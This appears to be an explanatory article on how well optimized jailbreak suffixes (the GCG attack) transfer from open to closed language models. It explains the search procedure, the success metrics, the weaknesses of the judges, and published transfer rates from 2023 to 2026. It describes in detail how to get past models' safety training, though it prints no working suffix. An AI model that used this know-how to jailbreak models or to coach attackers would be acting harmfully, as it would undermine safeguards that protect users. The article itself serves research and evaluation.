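# Transfer rates of optimized jailbreak suffixes across language models

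## What is an optimized jailbreak suffix, and how is its transfer measured?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are stories or role-plays that people write by hand. An optimized jailbreak suffix is a short string, usually gibberish, that a search algorithm finds on an open model and an attacker then pastes after a harmful request. A suffix transfers when it works on a model it wasn't optimized on. The source model is the one the search ran on, and the target model is the one that receives the finished suffix. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported that suffixes found on small open models also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, whose weights they could not access, but rarely worked on Claude 2.

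### What the search does

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It builds an answer one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far and then picking one. Safety training makes a refusal the likely response to a harmful request. The harmful answer usually remains possible but unlikely, and the attack is meant to make it likely again.

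Zou and colleagues named their search Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It does not aim at any particular harmful text. It aims at an opening, a phrase of the form "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, on the reasoning that a model which has begun to comply will probably carry on. The search looks for the suffix that minimizes

loss = −log p(affirmative opening | request + suffix)

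where p is the product of the probabilities that the source model gives to each token of the opening in turn. If the model is certain to begin that way, the loss is zero. If the chance is one in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9.

In the published experiments, the suffix is twenty tokens long. At each step, GCG computes the gradient of the loss to estimate how much replacing the token in a given position would lower the loss. The estimate is rough because gradients describe tiny changes, and replacing a whole token is a bigger change. GCG therefore uses it only to shortlist 256 candidates per position. It then picks 512 single-token swaps at random from the shortlist, runs each through the model to get its exact loss, and keeps the best before repeating the process. Five hundred steps require 256,000 trial prompts. For a universal suffix, which is meant to work on many requests, GCG adds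 up the losses over a set of requests and selects swaps based on the total.

A low loss does not guarantee a harmful answer. *AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024), which studies a modified version of the attack, describes models that begin with the target words and then refuse. Because the search optimizes only a proxy for success, someone still has to read the answers to judge whether the attack worked.

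Computing the gradient means working backwards through the source model's weights, the numbers set during training. An attacker can do this with a downloaded model. The company behind a closed model keeps the weights private and returns only the model's output, so GCG in this form cannot run on closed models. Transfer matters because it could get around this limit. If suffixes transfer reliably, anyone with a few open models can prepare an attack on a closed one and deliver it with only a handful of queries. If they do not, GCG mostly threatens models whose weights the attacker already has and could alter directly.

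### Transfer across requests and transfer across models

A suffix can transfer to new requests on the same model or to a different model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) calls these intra-model and inter-model transfer, and relates both to a "refusal direction" in the model's internal activations.

Suffixes often transfer well from one request to another. Wang and colleagues optimized universal GCG suffixes on 25 requests for each of seven open models. On average, the suffixes succeeded on 86.3% of those requests and on 80.3% of 100 requests not used in the search. These figures somewhat overstate GCG's performance, because the team ran each search ten times and kept the suffix that did best on the original 25. Ball and colleagues made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on every model they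 studied, and found that some failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

None of this shows whether a suffix will work on another model, and the word "universal" has been used in ways that confuse the two questions. Zou and colleagues used it chiefly for a suffix that works on many requests, while Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, dispute that suffixes work on many models. The two papers also test transfer differently. Zou and colleagues tried their suffixes on new models with new requests, so a failure could come from either change. In their main transfer experiments, Meade and colleagues kept the requests from the search and changed only the model, which isolates transfer across models.

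### The rates

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test requests on which the attack succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because the rate counts requests, not attempts. If a researcher allows ten attempts per request, the request counts as one success if any attempt works, which is much easier to achieve than success on a single attempt.

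If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to the open model Llama 2, 100 times each, without using any attack. They counted a request as a success if the judge classified at least one of its answers as compliant. The success rate was 100% when the judge was a list of refusal phrases and 50% when it was a language model.

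An ASR is hard to interpret without a baseline, since some models answer some harmful requests even without a suffix. Meade and colleagues therefore report ΔASR, the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, and set negative differences to zero. The correction can be large. Nguyen and colleagues attacked the open model Vicuna directly with GCG and found a success rate of 34% using a language-model judge. Vicuna had complied with 24% of the same requests without a suffix, so the attack added ten percentage points.

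When a study tests several suffixes, it must also decide how to combine their results. In an invented example, researchers put 100 harmful requests to a target model, which answers 8 of them without a suffix. They then try each of three suffixes on all 100 requests and count 30, 25 and 20 successes. At least one suffix succeeds on 45 of the requests.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
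| Mean ASR | (30 + 25 + 20) / 3 | 25% |
| Best-suffix ASR | highest of the three | 30% |
| Ensemble rate | requests on which at least one suffix succeeds | 45% |
| Mean ΔASR | (22 + 17 + 12) / 3 | 17 points |

All four figures describe the same answers from the same model. A reader who saw 45% in one paper and 17 points in another could easily conclude that the second team had failed to replicate the first. Published results differ in a similar way. Zou and colleagues report best-suffix and ensemble rates for closed models, while Meade and colleagues report the mean ΔASR over three suffixes.

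Which rate is appropriate depends on the question. The ensemble rate is relevant to an attacker who can try every suffix in a collection and recognize a useful answer. The mean ΔASR is more relevant to whether GCG dependably produces suffixes that transfer. The best-suffix rate is harder to interpret because it describes an attacker who knows in advance which suffix will do best on the target. If the researchers choose that suffix based on its results on the test requests, part of its lead may be luck.

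The ensemble rate depends on how much the suffixes' successes overlap. In the example, it could have been as low as 30% if the best suffix had succeeded on every request the others did, or as high as 75% if no two suffixes had succeeded on the same request. The ensemble also gives the attack three attempts at each request, while the baseline gets one. If the target model's answers to the same input vary randomly, a fair comparison also tries the bare request three times. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, one baseline attempt is enough.

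### Who decides what counts as a success

Each of these rates depends on a judge, the rule, person or model that marks each answer as a success or a failure. Zou and colleagues count an answer as a success if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the harmful task, and they acknowledge that this may require human judgment. The judge that takes the least compute in the field also comes from their work. It is a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and any answer that contains none of them counts as a jailbreak.

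Phrase matching is still used because it takes almost no compute, even on large sets of responses. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), for example, uses it as the primary measure for about 215,000 responses, alongside a language-model judge. But a response can contain none of the listed refusal phrases and still be useless to an attacker. It might refuse in unusual words, change the subject or be nonsense.

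People, classifiers or general language models can judge the answers instead. People are slow and expensive, so most studies use them only to check an automatic judge. A classifier such as Llama Guard is a model trained to label content as safe or unsafe. Researchers can also give a general model such as GPT-4 the request, the answer and written criteria, and have it decide whether the answer fulfills the request.

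*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 exchanges. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time on the 200 jailbreak attempts in the set. The last column below gives the success rate each judge would be expected to report in a new test if the true rate were 25% and the judge's error rates stayed the same. It uses a formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, which multiplies the true success rate by the share of real successes the judge catches, then adds the true failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the judge wrongly counts as successes.

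| Judge | Agreement with experts | Failures wrongly passed | Successes missed | Reported rate if the truth is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 71% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 42% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 30% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 32% |

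The 71% figure probably overstates the weakness of phrase matching. A third of the exchanges involved harmless requests, and an ordinary answer to a harmless request contains no refusal phrase. In a transfer test, most failures are plain refusals, which a phrase list detects well. Still, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a similar weakness on 100 exchanges involving only harmful requests, where phrase matching wrongly counted 53.2% of the failures as successes, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4.

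Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard as their classifier, which missed about three in five successful jailbreaks in the JailbreakBench comparison. Some of the gap between their low transfer rates and the high rates of 2023 could therefore come from Llama Guard's tendency to label jailbroken responses as harmless. Phrase matching tends to make the opposite error.

In the AttnGCG experiments, the measured success rate depended on how the answers were judged. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary GCG directly on seven open models, using 100 requests from AdvBench, the test set that Zou and colleagues had published with the attack. The average success rate was 74.1% when judged by phrase matching and 64.3% when GPT-4 judged the same attacks. They attribute the gap to incomplete answers and to late refusals, which phrase matching missed because it checked only the first few words of each answer.

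The gap between the two judges varied by model, so subtracting ten points from every phrase-matching score would not correct for it. Both judges gave 47% for Llama-2-Chat-13B, and they differed by one point for Mistral-7B. For Gemma-7B, phrase matching gave 90% and GPT-4 gave 63%. Phrase matching therefore makes Gemma-7B look nearly as easy to break as Mixtral, which scored 93%, while GPT-4 puts its rate twenty points below Mixtral's. Nguyen and colleagues found a wider spread with GCG on three open models, where the average was 66% by phrase matching, 21% by a trained classifier and 27% by a language model.

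A good language model is the best automatic judge, but its accuracy depends on the answers it has to judge. Ball and colleagues compared their judge, Llama-3-70B, with human raters and found 98.65% agreement. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels on answers to several attacks, including GCG, and found that four specialized safety judges often did little better than chance. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that a first automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the easy refusals and left a higher share of doubtful cases. Their human raters also counted any attempt to comply as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked. A stricter definition would have lowered the attacks' success rates further.

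Judge errors are most troublesome for measuring transfer when they differ between target models. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two models are equally vulnerable, with a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's answers. If its mistakes lean in opposite directions on the two models, the reported rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe way of answering peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models. A study that compares target models would need to check its judge on each one separately, which Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreaking studies rarely do.

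## How well did the suffixes of 2023 transfer?

Before testing transfer, Zou and colleagues attacked open models directly. They optimized one universal suffix for Vicuna-7B and another for Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 25 requests for each, then tried each suffix on 100 new requests. The Vicuna suffix succeeded on 98% and the Llama-2 suffix on 84%. AutoPrompt, an older method that tests replacements at only one token position per step, also reached 98% on Vicuna-7B but only 35% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

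Even with full access to the weights, GCG worked less well on Llama-2 than on Vicuna. With a separate suffix optimized for each of 100 requests, the attack succeeded on 99 for Vicuna-7B and 56 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. On Llama-2, these tailored suffixes did worse than a universal one, even though finding a suffix that works across many requests should be harder.

The published transfer rates come from suffixes optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco models, not from the suffix behind the 84% figure. Llama-2 was only a target in that experiment. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had broken Meta's open chatbot when Zifan Wang, a co-author, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and to their surprise it worked. This sequence makes it easy to assume that the same suffix broke both chatbots.

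### The design of the transfer test

Zou and colleagues ran three 500-step searches on 25 requests and kept the lowest-loss suffix from each search. Two of the searches used Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B and differed only in their random seed. The third added two more open chat models, Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B, and minimized the combined loss over all four. They also joined the three suffixes end to end to make a fourth.

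They then tested 388 other requests on five closed models: the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, PaLM-2, Claude 2, and a model they label Claude-1. This was claude-instant-1, Anthropic's lighter and cheaper model at the time. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, they set the sampling temperature to zero so that the same input would give the same answer. They used different settings and a more lenient success rule for PaLM-2, so its results are hard to compare with the others.

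The requests came from AdvBench, the team's own test set. It contains 500 harmful strings, which an attack must make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviors, which are instructions the model should refuse. The transfer test used only behaviors. The team wrote 50 of these by hand and had an uncensored version of Vicuna generate more, ten at a time, from five random examples.

A model that imitates a few examples tends to repeat itself. In *HarmBench*, a later test set, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), who include Zou and Wang, count only 58 unique behaviors in AdvBench. Many requests in the transfer test therefore probably resemble one of the 25 used in the search, so they are less new than "held-out" suggests. The repetition also makes the measured success rate less precise. With 388 unrelated requests, a success rate near 47% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage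 points either way. If similar requests always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 58 independent trials, and the margin would be about 13 points.

### Results on closed models

The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, that Zou and colleagues report. The second row is a simple baseline in which the prompt includes a plain-English instruction to start the answer with "Sure, here's". The third row gives the better of the two Vicuna suffixes. The ensemble covers the three suffixes and their concatenation.

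| Attack | Source models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | none | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request + "Sure, here's" | none | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better Vicuna suffix | Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Vicuna, Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Concatenation | Vicuna, Guanaco | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
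| Ensemble | Vicuna, Guanaco | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Success rates on four of the five models are well above the baselines, but they vary with how the suffixes are used. For GPT-4, the rate is 34.5% with the better Vicuna suffix, 24.2% with the concatenation and 46.9% for the ensemble, against 8.0% with no attack. The ensemble figures are the best known. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, a set of lecture slides by Wang, Zou and colleagues, charts only those figures alongside the rates with no attack.

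The table leaves out the weaker Vicuna suffix, so it gives only bounds on the mean ΔASR that Meade and colleagues later used. For GPT-4, the mean over the three separate suffixes would be about 16 points if the weaker one never worked and about 25 points if it worked as well as the better one. For GPT-3.5, the mean would be between 26 and 37 points. Those are still large effects, but roughly half as large as the ensemble figures suggest, or less.

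Concatenating suffixes raised the rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6%, which accounts for most of the ensemble's 86.6%. On GPT-4, the concatenated suffix did worse than either of the others in the table. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4 more often failed to understand a request followed by so much gibberish and asked for clarification. Those answers count as failures of the attack, but they are weak evidence about GPT-4's safety training.

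On Claude-1, the better Vicuna suffix succeeded on 2.6% of requests, and the suffix optimized on both Vicuna and Guanaco models succeeded on 37.6%. Adding the Guanaco models may explain the difference, but only one suffix, from one search, used them. Without a second Guanaco run, the experiment can't separate the effect of the source models from chance variation between searches. Judged by the Vicuna suffixes alone, Claude-1 would have looked almost as robust as Claude 2, so a low rate from one or two suffixes is weak evidence that a model resists the attack.

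Claude 2's 2.1% is about 8 requests out of 388. Neither Vicuna suffix worked on any request. The rates for the other two correspond to 7 requests and 5, so both must have worked on 4 of the 8. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. The team stresses that Claude 2 never complied without an attack, and that the suffixes therefore caused even these few successes. Their screenshots also include a harmful answer from Claude 2, but it required a hand-written step before the request as well as a suffix, so it is not an example of the automatic transfer that the table measures.

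The table also excludes a second manual step. One author reworded the requests that GPT-3.5 still refused, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and GPT-3.5 then complied with nearly all of them. This suggests that GPT-3.5 was already close to complying, but it is no longer a test of a finished suffix.

### PaLM-2 had eight chances to fail

Zou and colleagues ran PaLM-2 at its default sampling settings, with a temperature of 0.9, because they found that this made harmful answers more likely. The answers varied between tries, so the team checked eight responses to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them complied. They checked only one response per prompt from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Claude models.

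The paper does not convert the PaLM-2 rates into rates for a single response, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that every response to every request has the same chance p of complying. Setting 1 − (1 − p)^8, the chance of at least one success in eight tries, equal to the 36.1% measured for the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix gives

p = 1 − (1 − 0.361)^(1/8) ≈ 0.054

or about 5.4%. On that assumption, someone who pasted the suffix after a request and read one answer would have succeeded about once in eighteen tries.

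The real average was probably higher than 5.4%, because requests differ in how likely a model is to comply with them. Eight tries add little for a request that nearly always succeeds and nothing for one that never does. In the extreme case, PaLM-2 would always comply with 36.1% of the requests and never with the rest, and the single-response rate would also be 36.1%. From the published figure, we can tell only that the true average lies between 5.4% and 36.1%. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated the chance of compliance for each request on Llama 2, without a suffix, and found that these chances vary and that the sampling temperature changes their distribution.

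They also varied the sampling settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost never succeeded had a small chance of success, so some succeeded over repeated tries. Something similar may have happened with PaLM-2. If so, the default settings looked more dangerous partly because the team drew eight responses.

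The ensemble compounds the problem because four suffixes with eight responses each give the attack up to 32 chances per request against PaLM-2. A success rate of only about 3% per response could produce the reported 66.0%. PaLM-2's position in the table is therefore unreliable. Its ensemble rate is 19 points above GPT-4's, but the attack had at most four chances per request against GPT-4, and PaLM-2 may well have been harder to break with any one attempt.

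The suffixes clearly had an effect on PaLM-2, and only the size of that effect is in doubt. If the team applied the same rule to the requests without a suffix, as their description implies, PaLM-2 gave 3,104 responses to them and complied in none.

### Figures that disagree

Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper gives inconsistent transfer rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table lists ensemble rates of 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, but the text elsewhere gives 87.9% and 53.6%, and the introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two models. The 84% figure doesn't appear in the table's GPT columns, and it happens to equal the rate of the direct attack on Llama-2, so the two are easy to confuse. The figures for PaLM-2 and Claude 2 agree throughout, apart from rounding.

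The difference for GPT-3.5 is trivial. For GPT-4 it is 26 requests, enough to determine whether the attack worked more than half the time, as the paper states at one point. The table is the better source because it breaks the result down by suffix and the lecture slides have the same numbers, rounded to 87% and 47%. The other figures may be from an earlier round of testing, though the paper does not explain them.

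The paper's account of the source models is also inconsistent. The introduction lists three (Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-7B), while the description of the experiment adds Guanaco-13B.

The rates also depend on evaluation choices that researchers had not yet standardized, so differences of a few points matter less than they might seem to. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the target model may generate can shift a success rate by up to 30% when researchers judge success by phrase matching. They call comparisons between papers "effectively meaningless" when this setting differs.

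### Transfer to open models

Zou and colleagues also tried the suffixes on open models of similar size, including Pythia-12B, Falcon-7B, ChatGLM-6B, MPT-7B, Stable-Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat-7B. They report success rates close to 100% on several models that were not used to find the suffixes. ChatGLM-6B was much harder to jailbreak, but the suffixes still worked some of the time. In a separate test, suffixes optimized only on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. This is the least surprising kind of transfer, since these are versions of the same model.

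Several of these targets split text into tokens differently from the source models, so they received each suffix as a different sequence of tokens from the one the search had built. The suffixes often worked anyway, which means that their effect on these targets cannot depend entirely on one model's vocabulary.

The near-perfect rates also need to be compared with baselines. On Pythia-12B, the plain instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" did about as well as the optimized suffixes, so that result is no evidence for GCG in particular. On the rest, GCG beat the instruction by a wide margin. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the chart's main bars show the average over the three suffixes according to the caption, but the highest of the three rates according to the text. If the text is right, the open-model results have the selection problem that comes from reporting the best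 suffix.

### Disclosure before publication

The team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. Metz (2023), reporting for *The New York Times*, writes that the team told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the same week the paper came out, so the companies had only days to respond. Anthropic told him that it was looking for ways to block such attacks and that there was "more work to be done". OpenAI and Google said they were continuing to strengthen their models. The researchers published some of their suffixes and withheld others to limit misuse.

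Zou and colleagues warned on the project's website that some of the exact strings would probably stop working after a while. WIRED reported in August 2023 that each of the three companies had already blocked the attacks described in the paper but had not found a general way to block such attacks.

The rates in the table therefore describe particular versions of five models before their makers had reacted. If a later version refuses a published suffix, that shows very little about transfer, because a company can block a known string without making the model more resistant to a new one. A fair repeat of the experiment needs new suffixes or unpatched models.

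## What have later studies found?

Later studies find that GCG suffixes still transfer well to GPT-3.5 and some open models, but plain GCG succeeds less than 5% of the time against most newer closed models. Other attacks prepared on open models succeed much more often, so GCG's low rates do not show that newer models resist transferred attacks in general.

Within three months of the 2023 paper, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) raised the first doubts in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*. Two 2024 studies, one by Meade and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues, tested more models. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) and *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used plain GCG as a baseline for their own attacks. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested the newest target models in *Assessing Automated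 Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*.

The table gives rates for plain GCG only. The figure from Meade and colleagues is a mean ΔASR, and the others are plain success rates.

| Study | Date | Source model | Target model | Judge | Suffixes or attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Oct 2023 | Vicuna, Guanaco | ChatGLM2-6B | Marcoroni-7B | 1 suffix | 21% |
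| Zhang and colleagues | Oct 2023 | Vicuna, Guanaco | Llama-2-7B-LoRA-assemble | Marcoroni-7B | 1 suffix | 41% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Oct 2023 | Vicuna, Guanaco | Marcoroni-7B | Marcoroni-7B | 1 suffix | 50% |
| Meade and colleagues | 2024 | Vicuna, with or without Guanaco | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B, Starling-7B-β | Llama Guard | mean of 3 suffixes | 0 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | GPT-4 | not stated | 40% |
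| Wang and colleagues | 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5, November 2023 version | GPT-4 | not stated | 74% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5, January 2024 version | GPT-4 | not stated | 82% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemini Pro | GPT-4 | not stated | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 preview | GPT-4 | not stated | 3% |
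| Wang and colleagues | 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | not stated | 2% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2025 | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5 | Llama Guard 2 | 1 suffix, chosen from 50 | 20% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2025 | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 2 | 1 suffix, chosen from 50 | 2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Mar 2026 | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 | phrases, GPT-4 Turbo, then people | 1 suffix | 30% |
| Xu and colleagues | Mar 2026 | Vicuna-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | phrases, GPT-4 Turbo, then people | 1 suffix | 4% |
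| Xu and colleagues | Mar 2026 | Vicuna-7B | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2 Flash | phrases, GPT-4 Turbo, then people | 1 suffix | 0% |
| Hofer and colleagues | June 2026 | Qwen3-4B | three larger Qwen3 models | check of the agent's actions | mean of up to 4 strings, 6 runs each | 22–36% |
| Hofer and colleagues | June 2026 | Qwen3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | check of the agent's actions | mean of up to 4 strings, 6 runs each | 2–8% |
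| Hofer and colleagues | June 2026 | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | check of the agent's actions | mean of up to 4 strings, 6 runs each | below 2% |

### An early doubt

Zhang and colleagues used the 2023 method with the same four source models and tested one suffix on all of AdvBench. Vicuna-7B, one of the source models, gave harmful answers to 77% of the requests, as judged by the open model Marcoroni-7B. On three open models not used in the search, the rate was between 21% and 50%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that GCG does not transfer strongly.

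The drop depends on how the answers are judged. When judged by phrase matching, the rate was 73% on Vicuna, 63% on ChatGLM2 and 95% on the other two models. Some answers that passed this test were useless to an attacker. In one example, the suffix happened to contain words that suggest a programming tutorial, and the target model answered a hacking request with a harmless practice script.

The harmfulness judge was flawed because it saw only the answer, not the request, and was also one of the three targets. By its ratings, a plain instruction to start with "Sure, here is" succeeded more often than the optimized suffix on two of the three new models. Because these results came from one suffix found in one search, they gave reason to question the near-perfect open-model rates of 2023 but were too limited to replace them with better estimates.

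### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues ran a much larger test. They took three sets of source models from the 2023 work: Vicuna-7B alone, Vicuna-7B with Vicuna-13B, and both Vicuna models with the two Guanaco models. For each set they optimized three suffixes, allowing up to 24 hours per search, and tried them on 13 open models. They used 25 requests from a subset of AdvBench that other researchers had curated for variety. They cut off the answers at 64 tokens and used Llama Guard to judge them.

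Transfer varied widely by target model. Suffixes from two of the three source sets transferred to some extent to MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes from the two Vicuna-only sets transferred to Guanaco-7B. The mean change in attack success rate (ΔASR) was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-β.

None of those three models complied with any AdvBench request without a suffix. A ΔASR of zero therefore means that Llama Guard flagged none of the 75 answers for each source set, 25 for each of three suffixes. Llama Guard misses many successful jailbreaks, but if the suffixes had worked 30% of the time and it had caught only 39% of the successes, as in the JailbreakBench comparison, it would have flagged about nine answers. It could have missed a true success rate of a few percent.

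In a second experiment, Meade and colleagues optimized suffixes on the models that had been most resistant: two Llama-2, two Gemma and two Starling models. They used each model alone and then each pair from the same family, again with three suffixes per set of models. None of the nine sets produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes did not transfer even between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat, whereas the 2023 suffixes had transferred easily between sizes of Vicuna.

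The Llama-2 result is weaker than it looks, because many of the searches failed on their own source model. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, two of the three suffixes never worked, so the mean of 4 points must come entirely from the third, which succeeded on 3 of 25 requests (12%). A suffix that barely works on its source model is little evidence of whether the target shares the same weakness.

Other researchers have found effective suffixes for Llama-2. The best of Wang and colleagues' ten universal suffixes reached 81% on new requests, but they ran the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Meade and colleagues used Llama-2's standard system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, and gave the same prompt to the Starling models and to OpenChat-3.5, another model that resisted transfer. The prompt may have lowered the rates on all of these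 models, but it cannot explain the lack of transfer to Gemma-7B, which had no system prompt.

Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original requests and phrase-matching judge. They obtained similar rates on four open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put less weight on results from closed models because a company may have blocked the attack or added filters without announcing it.

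They write that their results do not contradict those of Zou and colleagues, and they do not deny that some suffixes transfer to the resistant models. They object to the claim of reliable, universal transfer. They would call GCG reliable if most searches produced a good suffix, and transfer consistent if a suffix worked on most other models. The 2023 experiment ran three searches, too few to establish reliability in this sense.

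### GPT-3.5 and its successors

Wang and colleagues found that new suffixes succeeded more often on two later versions of GPT-3.5 than on the June 2023 version, even though OpenAI had blocked the published attacks. Plain GCG suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 40% of requests on the June 2023 version, 74% on the November version and 82% on the January 2024 version. With Mixtral, another open model, as the source, the rates were 11%, 45% and 43%.

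The comparison doesn't include rates without a suffix, so part of the increase may be because later versions were more likely to comply with the request even without one. This is a particular concern for a fourth version, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, where the rates were 99% and 94%.

Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 42.7% on closed models "such as GPT-4", but eight of the twelve rates in that average are for versions of GPT-3.5. The other four average 6%, including rates of 3% and 1% on GPT-4 Turbo. In further tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, no rate exceeded 2%.

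Measured transfer rates can also go out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues found that suffixes optimized on Llama-2 had a 15% success rate against Gemini 1.5 Pro before Google updated the service on May 14, 2024. Four days after the update, the rate was zero. The test can't show whether Google retrained the model, added a filter or did both.

Xu and colleagues come closest to repeating the 2023 test of Vicuna suffixes. Their single GCG suffix, optimized on Vicuna-7B, reached 30% on GPT-3.5 but never worked on GPT-4 Turbo. The better Vicuna suffix of 2023 reached about 34% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test requests included the 25 used to find the suffix, which should have helped the attack. But GPT-4 Turbo flagged successes and people then confirmed them, which is a stricter standard than phrase matching. The paper dates from March 2026, but the models it tested are considerably older.

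Because a single suffix can fail by chance, Huang and colleagues also tested 50 GCG suffixes. They optimized each one on Llama-3-8B for a different request, then tried them all on 50 new requests. On GPT-3.5, the chosen suffix succeeded on 20% of the requests, and for 70% of them at least one of the 50 suffixes succeeded. On GPT-4o, both figures were 2%. On o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, all 50 suffixes failed on every request.

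Those rates are very low for 50 attempts, but GCG had also performed poorly on the source model, Llama-3. In an earlier test by Huang and colleagues, the best of 50 GCG suffixes worked on only 18% of requests to that model. The failures on GPT-4o could therefore reflect weak suffixes as well as a resistant target.

### Other attacks transfer further

Huang and colleagues' results with their IRIS attack support this explanation. IRIS changes the search objective by adding a penalty based on the refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity linked to refusing. With Llama-3 still the only source model, the GCG-based version reached 22% on GPT-4o and 30% on GPT-4, compared with 2% and zero for plain GCG.

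The paper's best-known rates are higher still, at 76% on GPT-4o, 66% on o3-mini and 48% on o1-preview, another reasoning model. These come from a different version of the attack, built on AutoDAN, which starts from a hand-written jailbreak. AutoDAN alone reached 56% on GPT-4o and 28% on o3-mini, so much of the success on GPT-4o may come from the human-written text. The 76% is therefore not directly comparable to plain GCG's 2%, which was measured with gibberish suffixes. The results still show that text prepared entirely on a small open model can jailbreak a much more capable closed one.

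Each of these rates describes one suffix chosen from 50. Huang and colleagues chose it by its results on the 50 requests used in the searches, then tested it on 50 others, so the choice didn't depend on luck with the test requests. They count only one response per test request from each target, so they seem to have chosen the suffix without using the target's responses. An attacker who tried all 50 suffixes would have succeeded at least once on 86% of requests on GPT-4o, 82% on o1-preview and 78% on o3-mini.

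The rates fell on less familiar requests. On HarmBench's 200 requests, scored by its own judge, the chosen suffix succeeded on 56% of requests with GPT-4o and 26% with GPT-4. Trying all 50 suffixes raised these rates to 83% and 58%. Both the requests and the judge had changed, so the size of GPT-4o's drop from 76% to 56% is hard to interpret.

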